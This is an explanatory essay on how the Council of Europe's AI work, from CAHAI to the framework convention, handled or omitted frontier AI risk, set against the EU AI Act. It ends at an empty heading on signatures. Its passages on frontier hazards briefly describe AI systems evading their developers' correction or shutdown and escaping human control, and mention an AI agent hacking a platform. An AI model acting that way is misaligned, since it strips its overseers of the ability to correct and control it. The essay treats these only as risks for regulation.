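# Human rights and frontier AI risk in the Council of Europe's AI work, from CAHAI to the framework convention

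## What was CAHAI, and how does its approach differ from frontier AI safety?

From 2019 to 2021, the Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) examined whether Europe needed a treaty on AI and what such a treaty might contain. CAHAI used a human-rights frame, identifying AI risks by asking which human rights, democratic processes or rule-of-law principles a system might harm. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the treaty, known as the framework convention, which deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in September 2024.

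People who work on frontier AI safety take a different approach, which has shaped much of AI policy since about 2023. They start with the most capable general-purpose models and ask what those models can do, above all whether they could cause or enable harm on a very large scale. The two approaches share some concerns, but they lead regulators to examine different systems at different moments.

### The Council of Europe and the reach of its treaties

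The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has 46 member states. Outsiders often mistake it for the European Union, and the Council of Europe's web page *Do not get confused* explains the difference. All 27 EU members belong to the Council of Europe, as do non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Documents from CAHAI's years list 47 members because Russia was a member until March 2022.

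The EU can pass AI regulations that apply directly to companies in every member state. The Council of Europe has no such power and works largely through treaties. The Council's *About Treaties* explains that these owe their legal existence to the states that sign and ratify them. Most are open to non-members by invitation. A government that signs a treaty but never ratifies it does not become a Party, meaning a state or international organisation bound by the treaty.

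The European Convention on Human Rights, in force since 1953, is the best known of these treaties. States that ratify it commit to securing certain rights for everyone within their jurisdiction, citizen or not. The European Court of Human Rights' *The ECHR in 50 questions* lists, among others, the rights to life, to a fair hearing and to respect for private life, and bans on torture and discrimination. National courts apply the Convention first. A person who has exhausted national remedies can then complain to the Court, whose judgments bind the state concerned. The Court can award compensation but cannot annul a national law.

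Nobody can bring a case against a company at the European Court of Human Rights. Its *Questions & Answers* warns applicants that the Court cannot deal with complaints against private institutions, and that they must themselves be the direct victims of the violation. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), CAHAI described how human rights obligations reach companies indirectly. Governments take on the obligations, then use national law to make private actors respect human rights and provide remedies when those actors fail to. If a firm sells software that discriminates, the person it harms sues the firm under national law. If national law offers no protection, that person's complaint to the Court is that the state failed to provide any. A Council of Europe AI treaty depends on the same route, so however strong its wording, it affects developers only through what each Party does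 domestically.

### CAHAI's mandate, members and papers

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up CAHAI on 11 September 2019. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), instructed it to examine the feasibility and potential elements of a legal framework for developing, designing and applying AI. The framework was to be based on the organisation's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The ministers had therefore chosen the standards before the experts met, and had not asked CAHAI to rank the dangers of AI from scratch. CAHAI was also small, with a budget for two three-day plenary meetings a year and a secretariat of one and a half posts.

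Each member state had one vote. Many others could attend and speak without voting, including the EU, the United Nations, and observer states such as Canada, Japan and the United States. The Council of Europe's factsheet *Terms of reference and activities of the CAHAI* gives a total of 129 representatives in April 2021. Of these, 47 represented member states, 26 internet companies, 24 the Council of Europe's own bodies, 17 human rights groups, civil society and universities, 9 international organisations, and 6 observer states. CAI's terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), name the outside organisations that had observer status in 2020 and 2021. Digital-rights groups and lawyers' associations are prominent among them, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Human Rights Watch and the International Bar Association. The Future Society and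 the Partnership on AI, which work on AI policy more broadly, were also observers.

The main dates are these:

- 17 May 2019: the member states' foreign ministers, meeting in Helsinki, agree that the organisation should explore a legal framework for AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019).
- 11 September 2019: the Committee of Ministers creates CAHAI, which first meets that November.
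- 17 December 2020: CAHAI adopts its feasibility study, which favours a combination of binding and non-binding instruments.
- Spring 2021: CAHAI consults governments, companies, researchers and civil society.
- 2 December 2021: CAHAI ends its last plenary meeting, having adopted its second main paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). The paper, which went to the ministers in early 2022, recommends a legally binding treaty that applies across sectors.
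- 1 January 2022: CAI takes over, with a mandate to negotiate.
- 17 May 2024: the Committee of Ministers adopts the framework convention. The 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, as the Council of Europe records on its AI pages.

CAHAI held its last meeting almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. General-purpose language models already existed, and OpenAI had presented GPT-3 in May 2020, seven months before CAHAI's feasibility study. But few people outside the field had used one, and "frontier AI" became a common term in government only in 2023. This timing alone is reason to expect CAHAI's papers to lack some of today's safety vocabulary.

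### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in late 2026. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions without a separate system for each task. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or lasting loss of human control over AI systems.

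Frontier AI safety focuses on a few hazards. A model might give someone without specialist training the guidance needed to make a biological or chemical weapon. It might find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them faster than defenders can repair the damage. Or an AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended and evade their attempts to correct it or shut it down, though specialists disagree about how likely this is. For a lawmaker, the common feature of these hazards is that the danger lies in an ability the model has before anyone chooses a use for it.

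Rules for frontier AI therefore fall mostly on the developer, and many of them apply before release. They usually identify the models they cover by a threshold of capability or of computing power used in training. They call for tests of dangerous capabilities, in which evaluators might have a model attack a simulated company network to see how far it gets. Developers write safety frameworks, which commit them in advance to specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. They also report serious incidents to an authority and protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards.

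Governments first jointly endorsed this way of thinking at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and the problem of keeping such models under control. The declaration was a political statement and was not legally binding. It also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, so the founding text of frontier AI policy included the older concerns too.

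### The EU AI Act as the current legal example

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, turned part of that thinking into binding law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, and the EU's governments and parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, the final law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

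The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, one that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the Act as adopted, the law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

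operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the line. This is a rough instrument. It measures what went into a model, and better training methods get more ability out of the same arithmetic. For that reason the developer may argue that a model above the line lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission may designate one below it.

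Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most of these developers signed a code of practice during that year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and order corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

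The EU began enforcing its AI Act only recently. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It is unclear whether the Commission has enough staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the whole evaluation unit at 36 staff, days after an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

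### A parole tool and a general model

CAHAI considered tools such as programs that score prisoners for a parole board by how likely they are to reoffend. Its feasibility study cites COMPAS, a risk-scoring system from the United States, and raises the concern that some such systems rely on traits a suspect shares with other people, such as address, income or nationality. Suppose that, among prisoners who would not reoffend, a program marks 40 in 100 from one ethnic group as high-risk and 20 in 100 from another. Of these prisoners, those in the first group are then twice as likely to get a score that may keep them in prison.

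A lawyer taking a human-rights approach would ask whether the difference amounts to discrimination, and whether this prisoner is losing his liberty because of what he did or because of where he lives. The lawyer would also ask whether the prisoner can find out how the score was produced and challenge it, and whether the board made its own decision or just approved the score. The answers depend on the setting. If a prison used the same scores only to offer extra counselling, most of these worries would shrink.

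Someone testing for catastrophic risk would dismiss the program within minutes, because it only scores prisoners and stealing it would give a thief no dangerous ability. An ordinary computer can fit a simple version of it with a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations. The program might treat thousands of people unjustly, but neither a computing threshold nor a test for dangerous capabilities would detect this.

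When a general model can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, it is the safety evaluator who has many questions. The evaluator would ask how serious the flaws are, whether the model can write a working attack without human help, and whether it can combine several flaws into a full break-in. If the developer has trained the model to refuse criminal requests, the evaluator would ask whether the refusals hold against a determined user. Other questions are whether an intruder could copy the weights, which test result should stop a release, and who makes that decision. The evaluator can ask all these questions before the model has any customers.

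The human-rights lawyer has a harder start, because no one has suffered anything yet and the same request could come from a hospital's security team or an extortion gang. CAHAI wanted risk assessed in the context of a particular application, but a general model is not built for one. After an attack has shut down a hospital, the lawyer can readily ask about the patients' right to life, the privacy of their stolen records, and what the state had done to protect the patients. Case law about the right to life largely determines whether human-rights law can require protection before there is a victim.

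Neither approach replaces the other, and a legislature that adopts both still has to decide which to apply first. In the EU, for example, amendments in 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 but left the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, the National Law Review reports. As of December 2026, the Commission can demand access to the model that finds software flaws, but the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to the makers of a tool that predicts reoffending for another year.

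## What did CAHAI's papers say about safety, and what did they leave out?

CAHAI asked for safe AI systems in both of its main papers, but safety was never its main worry. In paragraph 2 of its December 2020 feasibility study, it named its concerns: discrimination, a surveillance society, weaker human agency, distorted information, interference in elections, digital exclusion and a harmful "attention economy". Only a few of the study's 179 paragraphs deal with systems that fail dangerously, or that criminals attack or use.

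### Context, precaution and red lines in 2020

CAHAI's members disagreed about how to define AI but agreed, in paragraph 9, on a "technologically neutral" approach, with the same rules applying whatever technique a system uses. They reasoned that a very precise definition might soon be out of date, and that a vague one would let countries apply the rules differently. In paragraph 10, CAHAI therefore defined the subject by its effects, saying that a legal framework should cover the cases in which developing or using AI, or automated decision-making in general, can affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On that definition, a simple scoring program and a large language model fall under the same rules, and a model's capability matters only through the effects it can have.

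In paragraphs 42 to 44, CAHAI recommended a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for riskier systems. It wanted regulators to judge the risk of each application in its context, because people can use the same technology for many purposes, with good or bad results. It also wanted assessors to ask whether using an AI system might be riskier than not using one.

For the worst cases CAHAI added a precautionary approach: restricting an activity that may cause serious harm before scientists have established how likely the harm is. Its example in paragraph 42 is a system that poses a significant risk in a specific context when nobody knows whether the harm could be undone. Under paragraph 43, states should consider further restrictions if an application may pose "significant" or unknown risks and existing law offers no adequate way to reduce them. Where essential, they should consider a ban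 or moratorium, which CAHAI called a red line.

"Unknown" is broad enough that a government worried about a new frontier model could quote it. But paragraph 43 starts from a context-specific assessment of an application, and a newly trained model may not have an application yet. CAHAI's examples were remote biometric recognition and other tracking that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring, and AI that covertly manipulates people. CAHAI also expected developers to object that they would be at a disadvantage to competitors abroad, and it suggested an international agreement on red lines in response. The same argument would support limits on dangerous models equally well, though CAHAI did not use it for that.

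### Safety, misuse and the power to disable a system

Prevention of harm is one of nine principles in the feasibility study. CAHAI applied it to individuals, society and the natural environment (paragraphs 100 to 102). It called for attention to the safety and security of AI systems, including their robustness and reliability, and for measures against "adversarial attacks or malicious uses". It said states should make developers and deployers meet safety requirements by design and test systems before and during use, and it linked these duties to the right to life. The wording is broad enough to cover an accident that kills thousands, but CAHAI did not say what testers should look for or which result should stop a release.

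CAHAI came closest to discussing a present-day frontier hazard in paragraph 48, where it listed ways criminals were already using AI, including scanning systems for vulnerabilities and "autonomous cybercrime by machines". It said the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, already applies to such acts. That treaty covers offences, electronic evidence and cooperation between states, so it works mainly after someone has committed a crime. CAHAI did not propose any duty in that paragraph for the developers of these tools.

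Among the duties after paragraph 104, CAHAI wrote that a qualified human being should be able to disable any AI system or change how it functions, "whenever necessary and possible". The surrounding text is about officials who defer to a machine's decision or have no time to review it. CAHAI wanted someone with real authority to overrule the system, and assumed that the system would then stop. Read literally, "possible" also exempts the hardest case, a system that nobody can disable.

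In paragraph 86, CAHAI identified another gap. A person whose rights an AI system has breached can usually go to court, but courts offer much less when the damage is to an election, a democratic institution or the legal system as a whole. CAHAI concluded that addressing such risks requires public oversight of how people design, develop and use AI. This reasoning fits catastrophic risk well, since harm to a whole society may leave no individual with an obvious case to bring. However, CAHAI's examples were all political and legal.

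### Narrower grounds for a ban in 2021

*Possible elements*, which CAHAI adopted in December 2021, is shorter and closer to a treaty outline. In paragraph 6, CAHAI excluded national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts it outside the organisation's remit. It left open whether a treaty could cover national security and "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. An AI model that finds software flaws is one example. In paragraph 9, CAHAI said an international framework should set principles and norms, without detailed technical parameters. A threshold in computing operations would be such a parameter.

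Paragraph 21 goes further than anything in the feasibility study. CAHAI wanted a treaty to allow for a full or partial ban on applications with unacceptable risk, and said that states should consider the same possibility for research and development. Such a ban could stop a project before it had a product or a user. It would be an exception to the general rule in paragraph 23 that research and development should be free, within certain limits, with due consideration for safety and security and in full compliance with human rights standards.

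The 2021 paper set a stricter test for a ban, though. States should consider one only after identifying an unacceptable risk "on an objective basis" and finding no other feasible measure that works equally well. They should also have a procedure for lifting it. The paper does not use the word "precautionary". A year earlier, an unknown risk could have been reason enough to consider a ban. The change matters most for hazards that leave little evidence before they cause harm.

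The remaining safety provisions are brief. In paragraph 26, CAHAI proposed a rule on preventing "unlawful harm" and left the term to be defined later. In paragraph 30, it asked for provisions on robustness, safety and cybersecurity alongside transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability. It described transparency, explainability and accountability, but not safety, as "of paramount importance" for individual rights. In paragraph 31, it called for the necessary level of human oversight throughout a system's life.

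### Muller's paragraph on "Future scenarios"

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights* (Muller, 2020), an expert paper for CAHAI, warned about more distant risks in its final part, "Future scenarios". That part is a single paragraph of three sentences (paragraph 79).

In the first, Muller writes that one can hypothesise critical long-term concerns and that researchers are studying them. Muller adds that these concerns call for a risk-based approach because of possible "unknown unknowns" and "black swans", meaning rare events that nobody foresaw. In the second, Muller gives artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and super-intelligence as examples, noting that none of them existed and that some people consider them long-term concerns while many others find them unrealistic. In the third, Muller writes that "close monitoring of these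 developments is necessary" to determine whether human rights, democracy and the rule of law need adapting, but does not say who should do the monitoring or what finding should lead to action.

Muller is more concrete in paragraphs 49 to 51, where she warns that if a few centralised AI systems take over decisions that many people used to make, a single failure could be catastrophic. She mentions energy infrastructure, transport and hospitals, and calls a competitive race to develop AI a danger to international peace and security. In paragraph 68 she proposes spreading such decisions out and building in human oversight.

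The cover of Muller's paper carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily CAHAI's, and CAHAI used the paper selectively. The red lines and precautionary approach in the feasibility study resemble Muller's. CAHAI even referred readers to her paragraph 77, which lists possible new rights and comes two paragraphs before "Future scenarios". But it did not mention general intelligence or super-intelligence in either of its main papers, and it did not repeat the warning about centralised systems. The closest it came to Muller's monitoring was to suggest, in paragraph 173, an observatory that could follow AI's effects on society.

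### How the Turing Institute's proposal scores a harm

CAHAI also wanted a method for assessing individual systems. Its Policy Development Group gave the task to the Alan Turing Institute, a British national research centre for AI and data science, according to the Council of Europe. In response, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed that a project team begin by giving each potential harm a number:

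risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood.

The values are as follows:

- **Gravity** runs from 1 for moderate or minor harm, through 2 for serious and 3 for critical, to 4 for catastrophic harm.
- **People affected** counts 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million.
- **Likelihood** is 1 for unlikely, 2 for possible, 3 for likely and 4 for very likely.

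A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. The examples below are invented, and the parole tool in them wrongly keeps people in prison.

| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic reaching billions, unlikely | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 | High |
| Benefit payments a day late for two million people, likely | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Moderate |
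| The same delay, very likely | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | High |
| Parole tool used on 5,000 prisoners, likely | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |

The rule ranks the pandemic above the delay if the delay is likely, but gives the two the same score if the delay is very likely. The parole tool ranks above both because Leslie and colleagues class the loss of individual liberty as catastrophic, along with loss of life and harm to the biosphere. A human rights lawyer could defend that choice, but it means that one death and the end of civilisation are rated equally grave.

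Risk analysts more often multiply severity by probability. Leslie and colleagues add them because their categories are roughly logarithmic. If each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity, adding steps is equivalent to multiplying quantities, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. The scale for the number of people affected rises tenfold at each step but stops at one million. If it continued, a harm to eight billion people would count 3.5, and the unlikely pandemic would total 8.5, or very high. The likelihood scale has a similar limit at the bottom, where "unlikely" includes anything from low to highly improbable, so a one-in-fifty chance and a one-in-a-million chance could both count 1.

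An unlikely harm can therefore never score more than 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The instructions explicitly raise the possibility that a risk is unacceptable only at a score of 8. Counting people is also a problem, because the figure comes from a question about how many people the system would affect if the project scaled as well as it could. A team building a tool for a few hundred laboratories might choose the lowest band, and a pandemic that began with misuse of the tool would then score only 5.5.

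Leslie and colleagues meant the score as a first sorting, and they added safeguards. A high score is already enough to require full diligence, and if it is based on a low likelihood, experts and affected people must confirm that estimate. The full impact assessment that follows either leaves likelihood out or treats it as secondary to severity. CAHAI's group had also asked for a precautionary method, so a separate questionnaire identifies "prohibitive" risk factors, which require preventive measures whatever the score. A team that followed these steps carefully would not dismiss the pandemic, provided someone had thought of it and entered it as a harm.

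Another objection is to the weights, which let severity contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4. According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the proposal does not explain the choice of ratio. The proposal cites United Nations guidance for giving severity priority, but the ratio does not follow from that guidance.

CAHAI's successor, CAI, adopted a version of the method, known as HUDERIA, on 28 November 2024 in the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the Methodology provides high-level concepts and processes, and a companion Model provides the tools. The OECD describes the adopted method as analysing risks by their severity and probability, so it kept the main components of the Turing score. It is unclear whether the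 method still adds them together, because assessors can weigh severity against probability without adding numbers. The Council of Europe calls the method guidance without legal effect.

### The omissions and their likely causes

Neither of CAHAI's main papers contains duties specific to general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems people build with them. CAHAI set no level of capability or computing power at which stricter duties would begin. It also did not discuss AI systems that escape human control or resist correction.

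Some passages come close to addressing frontier AI risk. CAHAI warned in paragraph 15 of the feasibility study that a system retrained on its own flawed decisions could start to function in a "malicious" way that is hard to detect. It asked for information about a system's capabilities in paragraph 108, but did not make any duties depend on them. In paragraph 158 it noted that pre-built AI and transfer learning, in which developers adapt a trained model to a new task, present challenges "that need to be considered", but it said no more about them. CAHAI said in paragraph 48 of the 2021 paper that using a system for a new purpose would require a fresh assessment. Every customer of a general model may use it for a new purpose, and CAHAI did not say who would reassess it.

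Some of these omissions are due to timing, since the committee was writing in 2020 and could not have copied rules that did not yet exist. But timing does not explain the omission of loss of control, because Muller had raised super-intelligence with CAHAI six months before the feasibility study. Her sources included *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how attackers might exploit AI.

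CAHAI's mandate explains the order of the concerns and, together with the Council of Europe's statute, the exclusion of defence. It does not explain the absence of duties for developers of powerful models. Such duties would have fitted within the mandate, because the ministers had asked about the development and design of AI as well as its application, and the right to life was among the standards CAHAI was to apply.

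The best-documented explanation for the missing thresholds and model-level duties is that CAHAI deliberately chose to regulate uses of AI. It defended technological neutrality and assessment in context at length, rejected detailed technical parameters, and warned in paragraph 177 of the feasibility study that an overly prescriptive treaty would not be future-proof. This was reasonable, since a fixed computing threshold can go out of date, but it meant that most of CAHAI's safeguards depended on someone first identifying a risky application.

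That choice does not explain why CAHAI said nothing about loss of control, and CAHAI gave no reason. Its members may have agreed with the many people who, as Muller reported, thought such scenarios unrealistic. Their focus on human behaviour may also have given them little reason to ask what happens when nobody is in control. In paragraph 10 they wanted a later definition to clarify which human behaviour the law would target, and in paragraph 12 they traced the effects of AI partly to the values and behaviour of the people who develop and deploy it.

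## How does the framework convention treat advanced AI?

The framework convention covers advanced AI but has no rules specific to it. The words "general-purpose", "frontier", "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024, Treaty Series No. 225) or in the explanatory report issued alongside it (Council of Europe, 2024). Paragraphs 7 and 8 of the report list documents that the drafters took into account or drew inspiration from, including the G7's 2023 principles for organisations developing "Advanced AI Systems" and the Bletchley Declaration. The drafters did not repeat the declaration's warning about catastrophic harm.

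The risks listed in paragraph 10 of the explanatory report are close to CAHAI's: discrimination, damage to democratic processes, loss of dignity or autonomy, and repression by governments. Paragraph 122 mentions "malicious or criminal use" of AI as a reason people need digital skills. The convention's preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to human health and the environment, but does not require them to.

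### What counts as an AI system

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce a result, which might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content. CAI took the wording of Article 2 from the OECD's November 2023 definition. It easily covers large language models but excludes programs that only follow rules written by people (paragraph 24), so the treaty is narrower here than CAHAI's plan to cover automated decision-making in general.

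The treaty applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems if those activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Paragraph 15 of the explanatory report gives examples of these activities, from planning to retirement, and includes building models and adapting existing ones. The treaty can therefore cover a company's training of a frontier model, even though the treaty text mentions only systems. It sets no threshold of capability or computing power above which extra duties apply.

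### Private companies

CAHAI had wanted public and private actors treated alike. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the drafts that CAI published between June 2022 and December 2023. The first, known as the Zero Draft, applied equally to public and private actors and gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. CAI removed both the equal treatment and these rights in the July 2023 draft.

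Article 3(1)(a) of the final text requires each Party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. The Party must declare how it will do so. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures". Those measures need not include new legislation and can be voluntary (paragraph 29).

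Governments' negotiating positions are mostly confidential, as CAI's secretariat confirmed to Stoyanova in April 2025. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs them largely from interviews, which are harder to check than a published record. According to Hoxtell, the United States insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, including work that companies do for public agencies. The Biden administration had little legal authority to go further. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

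The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let states opt out. The United States largely got the opt-in approach it wanted, but the Commission secured a requirement that states declare their choice. Civil society groups objected that most of the risks come from AI that private companies design and use.

The treaty binds every Party to address the risks that private-sector AI applications create, but lets each Party choose how. Hoxtell overstates this flexibility in describing the treaty at one point as excluding those applications. However, companies build most frontier models, so a Party that relies on voluntary measures could leave those companies with no enforceable duties under the treaty.

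### Bans and research

In 2021 CAHAI proposed that a treaty allow bans on applications with unacceptable risk, and that states consider bans on research too. The Zero Draft included part of this. According to Stoyanova, it had a category of significant risk and two forms of unacceptable risk. One form would lead to a full or partial ban if no other measure could reduce the risk, and the other directly to a ban. The draft also called for national supervisory authorities whose procedures might end in a ban. CAI had dropped the categories and these powers by January 2023, and its reasons are confidential.

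Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for "certain uses" of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Party may conclude that no ban is necessary. Paragraph 112 of the commentary keeps several of CAHAI's 2021 conditions: a Party should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, examine whether it can reduce the risk in another way, and have a procedure for lifting the ban.

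The framework convention did not adopt CAHAI's extension to research. Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work is done in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups had asked for duties across the whole lifecycle, and some wanted mandatory impact assessments at the design stage. Hoxtell reports that government officials broadly resisted these requests because they feared stifling innovation and thought the real risks arise in use. That reasoning is more convincing for a tool used in parole decisions than for a model whose weights could be stolen before release.

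The research exemption ends when developers release their systems, which must then in principle comply with the convention "in regard to their design and development" as well (paragraph 34). By then, many people may already have access to a dangerous model. Article 22 lets a Party give wider protection than the treaty requires, so a Party could still restrict the research under its own law.

### Precaution under uncertainty

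In 2020 CAHAI accepted that an unknown risk could justify restrictions. Articles 1(2) and 16(2) of the treaty instead tie a Party's measures to the "severity and probability" of harm, and neither the treaty nor its explanatory report uses the term "precautionary".

The difference between a precautionary approach and Article 16 matters when the probability of harm is unknown. Evaluators might agree that a model's escape from human control would be disastrous, but give estimates of its likelihood ranging from one in ten to one in a million. Under a precautionary approach, that disagreement would itself be a reason for restraint. Article 16 requires a Party to take account of both severity and probability but does not specify which estimate to use, so a cautious government and a relaxed one could both claim to comply.

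Some of CAHAI's concern remains in paragraph 108 of the commentary, where the drafters call the duration and reversibility of harm "very important". They also expected AI to create challenges that nobody could yet foresee (paragraph 10), and intended the treaty's coverage of the whole AI lifecycle to help with future risks. CAHAI stopped using the word "precautionary" in 2021, before CAI existed, and Hoxtell's account of the negotiating positions includes no dispute over it, so precaution may have been dropped before the negotiations began.

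### National security and defence

According to Hoxtell, US officials argued that the treaty should cover national security so that governments with poor human rights records could not join while exempting their security services. The European Commission could not agree because EU governments had given it no mandate to negotiate on the subject. Those governments had insisted on a similar exemption in the AI Act.

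Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Civil society groups helped secure the condition that such activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The exemption can cover private companies as well as government agencies, but the treaty still applies to a dual-use system insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security (paragraph 32).

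Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention. The drafters took the exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, as CAHAI had done, and noted that other international law continues to apply to military AI.

### Duties on oversight, reliability and risk

For activities within its scope, the treaty contains several duties that a government could apply to frontier AI. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks. The explanatory report's examples of oversight include monitoring developing capabilities, audits and, in some cases, protection for whistleblowers (paragraphs 63 and 64). These examples resemble current frontier safety policy, but they are not binding.

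Article 12 is weaker. Parties must take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems, which could include requirements on quality and security. Stoyanova points out that they must promote reliability but don't have to ensure it. The drafters wanted developers to treat safety and security as core requirements throughout a system's life (paragraph 87). A Party could rely on this to make a company protect its model weights, though neither text mentions weights.

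The commentary comes closest to addressing loss of control in paragraph 103, on Article 15. Under that paragraph, human oversight should, where appropriate, guarantee that a system has operational limits that "cannot be overridden by the system itself" and that it responds to its human operator. CAHAI had asked only that a human be able to disable a system where possible. But Article 15 covers procedural safeguards for people whose rights a system significantly affects, and the commentary applies the passage to systems that make or substantially inform decisions about rights. The passage would be hard to apply to a research model that evades its developer's controls but plays no part in decisions about people.

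Article 16 contains the main risk duties. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and these measures must:

- take account of a system's context and intended use;
- continue throughout its lifecycle;
- include monitoring and documentation;
- require testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes.

A Party may limit assessments by individual developers and users to categories of system it has defined in advance (paragraph 107), and it could make frontier models one of these categories. Testing can include giving independent auditors access (paragraph 109). The article refers to intended use, which is a poor guide for general models because the worst uses may be ones the developer never intended. But it also covers "potential impacts", so a Party can act before anyone is harmed.

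Article 26 requires each Party to have independent bodies with the powers, expertise and resources they need to oversee compliance. The commentary explains independence as distance from the executive and the legislature. Stoyanova notes that it does not mention distance from private companies, which could be a problem where those companies help write the technical standards. Much of the expertise in evaluating frontier AI is also held by the companies being supervised.

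### The case for a flexible text

The negotiators had reasons for leaving so much open. Thomas Schneider, who chaired CAI, argued that AI rules had to be binding but leave governments room to fit them into their own legal systems. Many EU governments, and the Commission, preferred a general treaty that many countries would join to an ambitious one with few members. A general treaty would make little difference within the EU, because the AI Act would apply there anyway. Hoxtell compares the result with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which has lasted for decades partly because its drafters did not tie it to particular technologies.

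Groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now warned that without enforceable rights the treaty risked becoming a declaration of principles. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had earlier called for a binding instrument addressed to "all stakeholders", with mechanisms to ensure that states carried it out. The Assembly warmly welcomed CAI's finished draft in 2024, but the choice over private companies is a clear retreat from its earlier request.

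Stoyanova also finds that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, but does not think a general text is necessarily weak. Under the AI Act, a system in a sensitive field such as asylum can escape the high-risk category if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task". The treaty has no such category, so nobody can escape its general duties that way. This argument is a good defence of the treaty's approach to public decision-making, but a weaker one for frontier AI, where the AI Act places specific duties on developers and the treaty leaves each Party to decide whether to impose any.

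The Parties could add such duties later. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and the drafters expected major changes to be made through protocols, which are separate agreements attached to a treaty (paragraph 149). Every Party would have to accept an amendment to the existing text. A protocol on advanced AI would therefore be the more natural route, but governments would have to reopen the arguments about companies and research that they settled in 2024.

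### Signatures and ratifications

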